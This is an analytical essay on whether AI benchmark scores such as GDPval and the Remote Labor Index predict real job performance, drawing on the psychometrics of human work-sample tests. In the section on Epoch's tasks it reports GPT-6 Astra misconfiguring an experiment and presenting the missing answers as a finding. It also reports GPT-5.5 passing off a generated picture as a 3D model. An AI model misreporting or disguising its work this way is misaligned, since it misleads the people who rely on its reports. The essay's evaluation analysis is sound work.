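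Foster and colleagues proposed a much larger correction in 2024. They argued that only about a quarter of the variation in performance ratings concerns the person rated, so researchers should multiply the square of the observed correlation by four. For work samples, this would raise the share of variance explained from 7% to 27%. The formula above gives the same result with a reliability of 0.25, which produces a validity of 0.52. *Operational validity correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, the reply to Foster and colleagues, defends the conventional correction.

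Neither correction helps if supervisors rate the wrong things. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), cite six studies in which 2,991 people had both a work simulation score and supervisor ratings. The correlation between the two was only 0.20, or 0.35 after corrections for range restriction and for errors in both measures. They blame the ratings, which they think are distorted by office politics and by how little of the work supervisors see.

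In the data they present, tests of quantitative reasoning had a corrected validity of 0.62 for predicting work simulations but only 0.31 for predicting supervisors' ratings. Simulations and supervisors' ratings evidently measure rather different things. If Cucina and Hayes are right about the ratings, the correlation of 0.33 understates how well a work sample predicts real proficiency. But supervisors may also notice cooperation or persistence, and the correlation may be low because simulations don't capture those qualities. We can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

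### The dispute over range restriction

**Range restriction** is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people who were already selected and so resemble one another. Suppose a company gives 100 applicants a memo test and hires the best 20. A year later, it can compare memo scores with job performance for only those 20. They all wrote good memos, so their scores differ little and predict little about their performance, even if the test was excellent at screening out the other 80.

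In the simplest case, where the company hired on the test alone, the correction is

corrected *r* = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

where *U* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If employees' scores are 90% as spread out as applicants', a validity of 0.33 becomes 0.36. If they are only 70% as spread out, it becomes 0.45.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but object to how earlier researchers applied them. In some validation studies, called predictive studies, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In about 80%, called concurrent studies, they test current employees. Usually only the predictive studies report how spread out the applicants' scores were, so meta-analysts calculated a correction from those studies and applied it to all the others.

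According to Sackett and colleagues, this overcorrects. The employees in a concurrent study were almost never hired using the test under study. Companies usually chose them through a mix of interviews, references and a manager's judgment, so their scores on the new test should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. The range of scores is seriously restricted only if the company was highly selective and its original basis for hiring correlates very strongly with the new test. When researchers have no credible estimate of the restriction, Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected and admitting that it is probably too low.

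This argument lowered the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests the most, from 0.51 to 0.31. A later meta-analysis of 113 studies from the 21st century put it at 0.23. It suggested that performance now depends less on cognitive ability because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork. Cucina and Hayes find this paradoxical, since jobs have become more complex and ability tests predict performance best in complex jobs.

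Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the argument's assumptions. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, they reanalyzed the 2022 paper's tables and concluded that a very strong correlation between the old hiring method and the new test is not implausible. They also cited studies in which companies hired 30% of applicants or fewer, and argued that one of the 2022 paper's correction methods understates the problem.

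*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that the amount of restriction depends on the test. Employees' scores are typically about 90% as spread out as applicants' on personality measures, but only about 70% on cognitive ability tests. The paper finds no compelling evidence that restriction is less severe in concurrent studies than in predictive ones. In a large 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs, cited by Cucina and Hayes, the two designs had nearly the same average observed validities, at 0.21 and 0.23.

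In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied that they had never opposed corrections where the necessary data exist. They think the situations their critics describe are possible but uncommon.

The critics' best evidence is that the two designs produce similar validities, but this evidence is indirect. Applicants may try harder on a test than employees do, and have more reason to fake, so the correlations could be similar for different reasons. Direct evidence would require both applicants' and employees' scores for the same jobs, and concurrent studies by definition have no applicants. The critics would instead use applicants' scores from national norms and reduce their spread by about 10%, because people who apply for a given job are a little more alike than the workforce as a whole. That seems a reasonable substitute where such norms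 exist.

The dispute over range restriction matters much less for work samples. Roth and colleagues describe both the old estimate of 0.54 and their own 0.33 as corrected only for unreliable measures of job performance, so range restriction can't explain the drop. The drop came from a different selection of studies. If Sackett's critics are right, the true value for applicants is somewhat above 0.33, but it would reach 0.54 only if employees' scores were about 54% as spread out as applicants'.

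### What a validity of 0.33 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.33 gives 0.11, so test scores account for about 11% of the variance in job performance. The other 89% comes from factors such as effort, health, colleagues and skills the test didn't cover.

Another common way to present a correlation is to split people into upper and lower halves by test score, then add half the coefficient to 50% for the upper half and subtract it for the lower half. With a correlation of 0.33, that gives roughly 66% above-average performers among the high scorers and 34% among the low scorers. These percentages are exact only when 0.33 is the correlation between being in the upper half on the test and being in the upper half on job performance. For ordinary, normally distributed scores, the split is closer to 61% and 39%.

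An employer can still gain a lot from such a test. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average can expect to perform 0.33 standard deviations above average in the job. If a company always hires the best scorer out of ten applicants, its hires will perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant. But a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the test still has about a 36% chance of performing below average in the job.

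The employer's gain comes from hiring many people. Among 100 employees who each scored one standard deviation above average, those who perform better than their scores predict mostly offset those who perform worse, so the group's average performance will almost certainly be between 0.15 and 0.52 standard deviations above the mean.

A company that gives the same AI system to 100 departments loses this protection because it has made only one selection. If the system is worse at the job than its score suggested, it is likely to be worse in much the same way in every department. So even if the human validity coefficient applied perfectly to AI, it would be less useful to that company than to one that hires 100 people.

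### Rankings and levels

A validity coefficient describes how well a test ranks the members of one population. If a lenient assessor gave every applicant 20 extra points on a work sample, the coefficient would stay the same, because the applicants' relative standing would not change. The claim that AI matches professionals compares the performance levels of two populations, which requires the same score to mean the same thing in both.

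Psychologists know this problem from comparing groups of people. Suppose some applicants take a bookkeeping test in their second language. The test may rank them accurately against each other, but an applicant who scores 70 could be a better bookkeeper than a native speaker with the same score, because the applicant lost points over the wording of the questions. To check for this, researchers compare the job performance of people from both groups who have equal scores.

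The equivalent for AI would be to compare the job performance of systems and people whose deliverables are equally good. High correlations within each group can't replace this comparison, because GDPval scores could perfectly predict the performance of human accountants and perfectly rank AI systems even if every AI system did worse on the job than an accountant with the same score.

Even the ranking of AI systems would be hard to validate with today's leading models, because range restriction affects them too. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored between 80% and 85% on GDPval, and differences that small would probably correlate very weakly with any other measure. Including GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, could produce a much higher correlation, but it would partly repeat the mistake of the old studies that left out the middle third. The result would show that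 GDPval distinguishes very weak models from very strong ones, which buyers already know.

### Traits that go together in people

People routinely infer more from a score than the test measured. Freiesleben points out that when we call a person a good reasoner, we also expect them to have a good memory and broad knowledge, and that we tend to expect the same of a language model described that way. This expectation has a basis for people, because in the best-supported theory of human cognitive abilities, reasoning, working memory and processing speed correlate with one another. Freiesleben recommends that researchers start from this theory when testing AI, but warns that abilities may be related differently in language models.

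People who write excellent reports are usually reliable in other ways too. An accountant, for example, learns to return calls over years in an office, but an AI system can learn to write reports without that experience.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose job performance is half deliverable quality and half follow-through (asking about missing information, keeping promises and correcting mistakes). Both are measured in standard deviations from the average employee, and they correlate at 0.5 among people.

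Take an employee whose deliverables are one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.5, her expected follow-through is half a standard deviation above average, so her expected overall performance is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Now take an AI system whose deliverables are just as good, but whose follow-through is one standard deviation *below* average:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The deliverables are equally good, but the employee's expected performance is better than that of about 80% of her colleagues, while the system is exactly average. Deliverable quality predicts performance well among people in this example, with a validity coefficient of 0.87, about twice that of structured interviews. The forecast fails for the system because it relies on a link between two traits that the system doesn't share.

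The employer would not have learned about this risk from experience either. If both traits are normally distributed, only about one person in 24 with such good deliverables has follow-through that poor, so a manager who has always trusted people with good reports will have been right nearly every time.

The size of the error depends on what the employer wants. Murphy argues that the same selection method can have different validity in two organizations with identical jobs, because one cares more about individual task work and the other more about helping colleagues. The table varies the weight of follow-through in the same way, and adds a system that is much better at it than people are:

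| Weight of follow-through | Employee, quality +1 | System, quality +1, follow-through −1 | System, quality +1, follow-through +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 1.75 |

All three have the same deliverable quality in every row, so they would get the same score on a perfect benchmark of deliverables. In the last row, their overall performance differs by more than two standard deviations.

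The link between these traits could be weaker in AI systems than in people, just as strong, or stronger. Developers could measure it directly, since Freiesleben notes that it is easy to run more tests on the same language model but difficult to put the same people through many different tests.

Finding enough models is harder. Versions from one company share much of their training, so ten of them aren't ten independent data points. Even with ten unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86.

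### Practice and repeated attempts

People can train for a work-sample test too, and Sackett and colleagues count this as an advantage. An employer can advise a rejected mechanic to practice aligning motors and apply again, which is much easier than advising him to become more intelligent. The practice will also make him a better mechanic.

But a correlation among people who differ naturally doesn't show what happens when training raises one trait on its own. In the example above, employees whose deliverables are one standard deviation better perform 0.75 better overall, because their follow-through also tends to be better. Training that improved only their deliverables by the same amount would raise overall performance by 0.5. If half of that improvement came from learning what graders like, useful work would improve by only 0.25.

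A mechanic coached for one test would have the same problem. It is a greater concern with AI because developers can train a system on far more examples of a task than any applicant could practice. OpenAI has already raised an experimental model's GDPval score through training.

An applicant also gets one attempt at the test, while an AI system can make several and submit the best. Suppose that a system succeeds at a task 39% of the time, as GPT-5 did, and makes four independent attempts. If it could always recognize its best attempt, its success rate would be

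1 − 0.61⁴ ≈ 86%

In OpenAI's experiment, a second copy of GPT-5 chose among four attempts. Together with other changes, this added only five points to the win rate. Probably the attempts shared many faults, or the second copy was not good at choosing. Both problems are likely to lessen. A score from repeated attempts is a fair guide for an employer who will also pay for several attempts per task, but it overstates what an employee gets from asking once.

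### The case for taking the score at face value

Supporters of these benchmarks can reply that most of this is irrelevant. The National Research Council says work samples are appealing in theory because the test is itself part of the job. If a company wants an AI system to write risk assessments, and graders have compared its assessments with an expert's, the company has learned something useful about the work it wants to buy, even without a correlation with supervisors' ratings. This argument from content validity is sound as long as the claim is limited to the kind of work sampled.

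Work samples explain 11% of the variance in job performance among people, but this low figure doesn't refute a claim that AI matches professional work. The percentage depends on how much people differ on the test, how much they differ in everything else and how supervisors rate them, so it doesn't mean that GDPval captures only 11% of job performance. Cucina and Hayes regard work simulations as measures of core task proficiency, an important outcome in its own right, and many of the studies that Roth and colleagues combined used work samples to measure performance rather than to predict it.

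An employer can also use AI for only part of a job. Someone who hires an accountant gets her punctuality, temper and manner with clients along with her reports, but a company can have AI write the reports and leave the clients to its staff. In the invented example, the system with poor follow-through would be a good purchase if a human colleague handled the follow-through and the colleague's time cost no more than the system saved.

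The benchmark may also omit qualities in which AI is better than any employee. GPT-5 completed its tasks in minutes instead of hours, and an AI system can work at night, take on 50 assignments at once and never resign. A win-or-tie rate reflects none of this. If the second trait in the table were availability instead of follow-through, the last column could describe such a system, and a score that ignored availability would understate its value.

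Strengths like these don't always make up for weaknesses, though. The example adds the two traits together, so a high value on one offsets a low value on the other. But a hospital can't offset a wrong dose with a fast reply, and a system that answers at three in the morning but hides a missing file may do more damage because more people rely on it. How far one quality compensates for another depends on the job, so an employer would have to work that out before adding the traits together.

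The evidence a company needs therefore depends on how it plans to use the AI system. It can rely largely on a good sample of graded reports if the system will draft reports for an accountant to read and sign. But if the company plans to replace the accountant, it needs to know how the system performs in all the work she did. Neither a win-or-tie rate nor the 0.33 correlation found among people provides that information.

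## What happens when benchmark scores are compared with real work

A company can test whether a benchmark score predicts how well an AI system will do its work by giving the system real tasks and checking the results. Researchers have done part of this. One team graded AI systems on freelance projects that professionals had already completed, another tried to automate its own staff's tasks, and others measured what people produce when they use AI in their jobs.

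### Projects from the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a set of 240 freelance projects, each with a brief, input files and the deliverable that a professional made. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) got roughly 200 of the projects by advertising on the freelance marketplace Upwork and buying samples of past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the others are digital work that the researchers found online and got permission to use. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data visualizations. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5), and the average project cost $633 (median $200).

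Like GDPval, RLI leaves out work that doesn't fit in a folder of files. It has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also has no back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. It passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of passes the automation rate. They first tried detailed scoring guides, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

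The evaluators have to imagine the client, because no real client received the AI's version. RLI is therefore closer to a hiring decision than GDPval is, but it is still a work-sample test.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
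| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 6% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026. The ranges account only for chance in which projects were included in the set. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are too close to rank, but Fable 5 is clearly ahead of both.

Some of the rise may come from the new test setup rather than better models. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Measuring how much the setup contributed would require running an older model in it.

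In the first round of tests, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client had ordered, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Later failures are less crude. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts but had carelessly rounded prongs. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

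Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's graders. But nearly every deliverable failed, so evaluators would often agree by chance. If each evaluator passed 4% of deliverables at random, two of them would agree 92% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.27. When evaluators instead chose between two AI deliverables for a separate ranking, they agreed about 75% of the time by GDPval's formula. RLI's evaluators therefore don't seem much more consistent than GDPval's graders when making a similar choice. The researchers audited every deliverable marked as a success, so false passes are probably rare.

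### GPT-5.5's two scores

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI. Both numbers are win-or-tie rates against one professional's deliverable, so the gap needs explaining. OpenAI's earlier models show it too:

| Model | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The two benchmarks rank the models in the same order but show different amounts of improvement. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GDPval score rose by 32 points, while the number of projects passed on RLI rose from four to six.

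RLI has an absolute standard, whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and GDPval does not. Part of the gap may exist because many documents that win on GDPval are unusable, but this would explain the whole gap only if about 93% of GPT-5.5's winning and tying deliverables were unusable. Experts rated only 29% of the older GPT-5's losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. RLI's standard is also more lenient in one respect, since work that meets the brief can pass even if it is slightly less polished than the professional's, while a GDPval grader would count it as a loss.

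RLI projects are also about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, and GDPval's first results showed lower win rates on longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional, pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Shortening RLI projects to GDPval's length would therefore probably not close the gap.

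The agent setup is unlikely to explain the gap between GDPval and RLI scores either. Most GDPval models got one attempt, while GPT-5.5 had a critic, a full desktop and up to a day on RLI. A weaker setup would probably have lowered its RLI score further. The setup still matters because many RLI projects require a model to operate design or video software through screenshots and mouse clicks, which current models do poorly.

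That leaves the kind of work as the most likely main cause. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. In their own first results, AI systems did well on writing, data collection, sound editing, image generation and code for interactive charts. The systems often failed when they had to look at or try out their own work to find mistakes, as in architecture and game development.

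A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the difference. If GPT-5.5 passed 84.9% of the RLI projects that resemble GDPval tasks and failed all the others, 18 such projects would account for its entire RLI score. RLI probably contains more than 18, since it includes administration, marketing and data analysis. If so, GPT-5.5 did worse on them than its GDPval score would suggest. One reason could be that clients ordered these projects from freelancers for their own purposes, whereas experts wrote GDPval's tasks for a test. Publishing RLI results by category would show how large the remaining difference is.

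Faults may also be easier to see in RLI. Its evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, which is enough to notice that a bathroom has crooked walls. Some of the gap could come from less visible errors that GDPval's graders miss.

Reading 84.9% as the chance that GPT-5.5 can do a professional's project would have been badly wrong for freelance designers and animators. It might be nearly right for people who write reports, but RLI has little evidence about them. The Center for AI Safety also makes a broad claim when it writes that RLI's trend "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing, because RLI covers about a third of one marketplace's categories and most remote workers are employees with colleagues. Outsiders can examine only ten of the projects, because the others are secret to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI labels the *Remote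 Labor Index* entry in its catalog of benchmarks "Not enough info".

### An employer's own tasks

A company considering AI would learn most by testing it on the tasks its own staff do. Epoch AI did this in its Automation Reports, which consist of 11 tasks drawn from its regular work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models received about the same context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model then had one attempt per task and no human help.

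*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The rubric listed the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch's page listing lead researcher Kelly Hong's work describes the tasks as "manually graded by our own standards".

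Hong and colleagues warn that 65% of the items is not 65% of the way to automation, partly because the models may have met the easier items. Arithmetic adds another reason. Suppose a task has 20 items, an employer needs all of them, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
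| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real rubric items aren't independent, and an employer may forgive a minor miss. Still, a rubric score can rise for a long time before the AI finishes any task, and then the number of finished tasks can jump. RLI may have a similar pattern, because one serious flaw is enough for a client to reject a project.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and failed more often on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a simple one. A manager might spot the bad chart at a glance, but would have to check the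 experiment's setup to discover that the output limit had caused the missing answers.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The two may still have been better at the work than the other four.

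Epoch's study is closer to an employer's decision than GDPval or RLI because the tasks recur, and the organization needs the results and knows what it would accept from staff. But Epoch both set the standard and applied it, and 11 tasks at one research group are weak evidence about other employers. Allowing only one attempt also makes the test harder than a job, where a new employee who makes a cluttered chart gets feedback and tries again.

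Epoch also removed the basic chart task because AI had become good at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping mastered tasks is sensible for tracking progress on unsolved work, but it means that readers can't use the score to estimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If a test drops every task the AI has mastered, the AI will fail all the remaining ones however much work it takes over. The chart task is also the only case here where a test result led to a decision about real work. Epoch could now check whether the charts made in daily use are as good as the ones in the test.

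A 65% score would be easier to interpret if a group of employees had done the same tasks from the same instructions. Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train and test AI, ran such a comparison for accounting, described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). The company hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark, and they scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took 30 minutes to three hours.

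Opus 5 beat the best accountant in the study on these tasks. The accountants were working from someone else's instructions, and a grader who compared their work with a model answer would have failed most of them, although they are qualified to do such work for clients. RLI, like GDPval, doesn't include a second professional's attempt at each project. If second professionals passed only half the time, RLI's 15.8% would look considerably better.

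Mercor's comparison has only four tasks, which it describes as well-defined and of medium length. Barton presents the comparison as a partial explanation for why AI seems to have added little to US productivity growth even though benchmark scores have soared. Perhaps the accountants would do better than Opus 5 on the parts of the job that Mercor left out to simplify the tasks. The study doesn't show whether they would, because it didn't measure anyone's performance at an accounting firm.

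### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

Researchers who can't observe real work often check a benchmark against other benchmarks. If two tests of reasoning measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two tests should agree with each other more than with a test of something else. Psychologists call these expectations convergent and discriminant validity, and Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers check both at once. They added a third check, that tests shouldn't agree just because they use the same method. Two multiple-choice tests may rank people alike because some people are good at multiple choice.

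In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers claimed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded four benchmarks because the top model was barely better than the median one, and four more because the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers.

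Capability benchmarks consistently ranked models in similar ways, but the rankings were often as similar between benchmarks of different concepts as between benchmarks of the same concept. A reasoning benchmark, for example, might rank models much as a knowledge benchmark did. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models differently. One popular bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

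Desai and colleagues tested whether sharing a scoring method or a concept predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed. A shared scoring method had about twice the weight of a shared concept. When they classified scoring methods only by whether they used an AI judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

This is a reason for caution about GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, since AI models grade both. If the two benchmarks rank models similarly, it could be because both measure skill at office work or because the AI graders favor the same kind of document. Desai and colleagues can't say which, because they left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model, which also excludes GDPval and RLI. A model that is better at nearly everything will lead most rankings, whatever they measure, and the study didn't remove this effect of general ability. That may be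 why reasoning and knowledge were so hard to tell apart.

Agreement about rankings doesn't imply agreement about levels either, and the Center for AI Safety found a good example. It built an AI judge for RLI that opened deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3% for four older models. Then they gave it work from two models it hadn't seen:

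| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did, enough to put GPT-5.5 above the 15.8% that Fable 5 earned from them. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because it can't operate professional software well. It would have had to open the 3D model to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake. An AI judge validated on last year's models should therefore be checked again when better models arrive.

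### Output where people already use AI

Unlike benchmarks, some studies measure real outcomes after a workplace starts using AI, but most of them don't include a benchmark score. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is evidence that AI can be useful to programmers, but it doesn't test whether any benchmark score predicts such results, because nobody compared the outcome with an expectation based on a score.

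The number of pull requests is also a poor criterion once an employer has set a target for it, because a developer can meet the target by splitting one change into two. The stable rate of reversals suggests that the work didn't get much worse, but it can't show whether customers got twice as much software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Again, the study tests the usefulness of AI, not the accuracy of a benchmark, but it shows how much the result of a validation study would depend on its criterion. A benchmark that led a company to expect twice as much software would look correct if the company counted code changes but far too optimistic if it counted releases.

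OpenAI's record of its own research comes closer to a criterion, or measure of job performance, for AI systems themselves. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

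These are tasks from an actual workplace, and many GDPval tasks are about as long. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they learn to stop assigning tasks the agents can't do, the rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. If they come to trust the agents more and assign harder work, the rate will understate the improvement. The 46% should also be compared with a human rate, because people don't finish everything they start either.

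OpenAI could use this record to test benchmarks by comparing each model's success rate on similar tasks with the score the model received before anyone used it. Success rates varied widely between kinds of task, which suggests that an average score would poorly predict success on a particular kind. Even a benchmark that predicted the 46% exactly would have misled a team that writes serving code.

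### The design of a validation study

To test what Caban calls a benchmark's predictive criterion validity, researchers would use the predictive design from studies of job applicants. They would record each system's benchmark score, put the system to work, and measure the results later. They would have to fix the model version, tools and instructions in advance.

The outcome measure should come from the job. For an AI system that prepares monthly accounts, it could be the share of reports the firm uses without correction, the number of errors found in the following quarter, and the hours staff spend checking and fixing the reports. Researchers would also want to count the problems the system failed to mention, which a supervisor may discover only by accident.

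People who judge the outcomes shouldn't know the benchmark scores. In some older work-sample studies, supervisors knew employees' test results when they rated their performance, which inflated the correlation between the two. A manager who has read that a system leads every benchmark may also excuse its mistakes. Where possible, the judges also shouldn't know whether a person or a machine did the work, though the style will sometimes reveal this.

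Human workers would also have to do the benchmark tasks under the same conditions and then receive the same kind of assignments. If accountants who score 70 on the benchmark have 80% of their reports accepted without correction, but AI systems with the same score have only 60% accepted, the score overstates the systems' value relative to accountants.

The study should assign work at random to people and systems. If managers send the easy accounts to the AI, it will appear better than it is. Real people should also interact with the system, since simulated users are an uncertain substitute. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated shoppers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which AI model played the shopper. The simulations overstated the systems' performance on moderately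 difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

### How many systems, teams and tasks

The obvious study would take the ten best-known models and correlate their benchmark scores with their performance at work. Suppose the correlation came out at 0.33, as it does on average for people. To find the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

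For 0.33, *z* is about 0.343. With *n* systems, its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), which is 0.378 for ten. The 95% interval for *z* therefore runs from

0.343 − 1.96 × 0.378 ≈ −0.40

to 1.08. Converted back into correlations, that is −0.38 to 0.79. The study would be compatible with a benchmark that picks out the worse systems, and also with one that predicts performance far better than any hiring test.

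| Independent systems | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.33 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.38 to 0.79 |
| 36 | 0.00 to 0.59 |
| 70 | 0.10 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.14 to 0.49 |
| 308 | 0.23 to 0.43 |

A study would need about 70 independent systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. Models from the same developer aren't independent, so a study that includes several of them would need more. For this reason, Desai and colleagues calculated their margins of error by model family. Their 53 models belonged to 31 families.

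Testing each system with more teams and tasks can't make up for having too few systems, but it can make each system's outcome more reliable. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and results from a single team have a reliability of 0.4 because they depend heavily on who is on the team. The expected correlation drops to 0.8 × √0.4, or 0.51, and with ten systems its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.86. If each system works with ten teams, the reliability of its average outcome rises to 0.87 and the expected correlation to 0.75, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.94. A study of ten systems could therefore show that a very good benchmark works, but it couldn't distinguish a mediocre benchmark from a useless one.

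Researchers can also compare kinds of task instead of systems. They could divide one system's work into 100 kinds of task and check whether it does well at work on the same kinds it did well on in the benchmark. With 100 data points, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.49. The result would help an employer decide which tasks to give that system, but not which system to buy.

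An employer may only want to know how often one system's work is acceptable. That requires no correlation at all, just enough deliverables from enough places. Deliverables from one team resemble each other, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 from different teams. If each team has *m* deliverables and the correlation between deliverables within a team is *ρ*, the effective number is the total divided by

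1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For 400 deliverables, a *ρ* of 0.1 and an acceptance rate of 85%, the spread across teams makes a big difference:

| Teams | Deliverables per team | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 37 | ±12 points |
| 20 | 20 | 138 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 4 | 308 | ±4 points |

Adding an equal number of human deliverables would let the researchers compare the two rates. In the last design, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points. Reviewing all 800 deliverables once would cost about $69,000 at the $86 per review that OpenAI's researchers estimated for GDPval, which is less than the roughly $79,000 OpenAI spent on grading a single model. Finding 100 teams willing to let researchers assign their work at random would be harder than paying for the reviews.

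The other practical problem is that models change quickly. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 for its October report and Fable 5.2 for the November one, so a study that waits a year for annual appraisals would describe models that few people still use. Researchers could get earlier results by measuring acceptance and rework within weeks, then tracking the same deliverables for errors that surface later. If they also kept the benchmark and the kinds of work fixed, each new model a company deployed would add a data point, and after a few years there might be enough data to show whether the scores predict anything.
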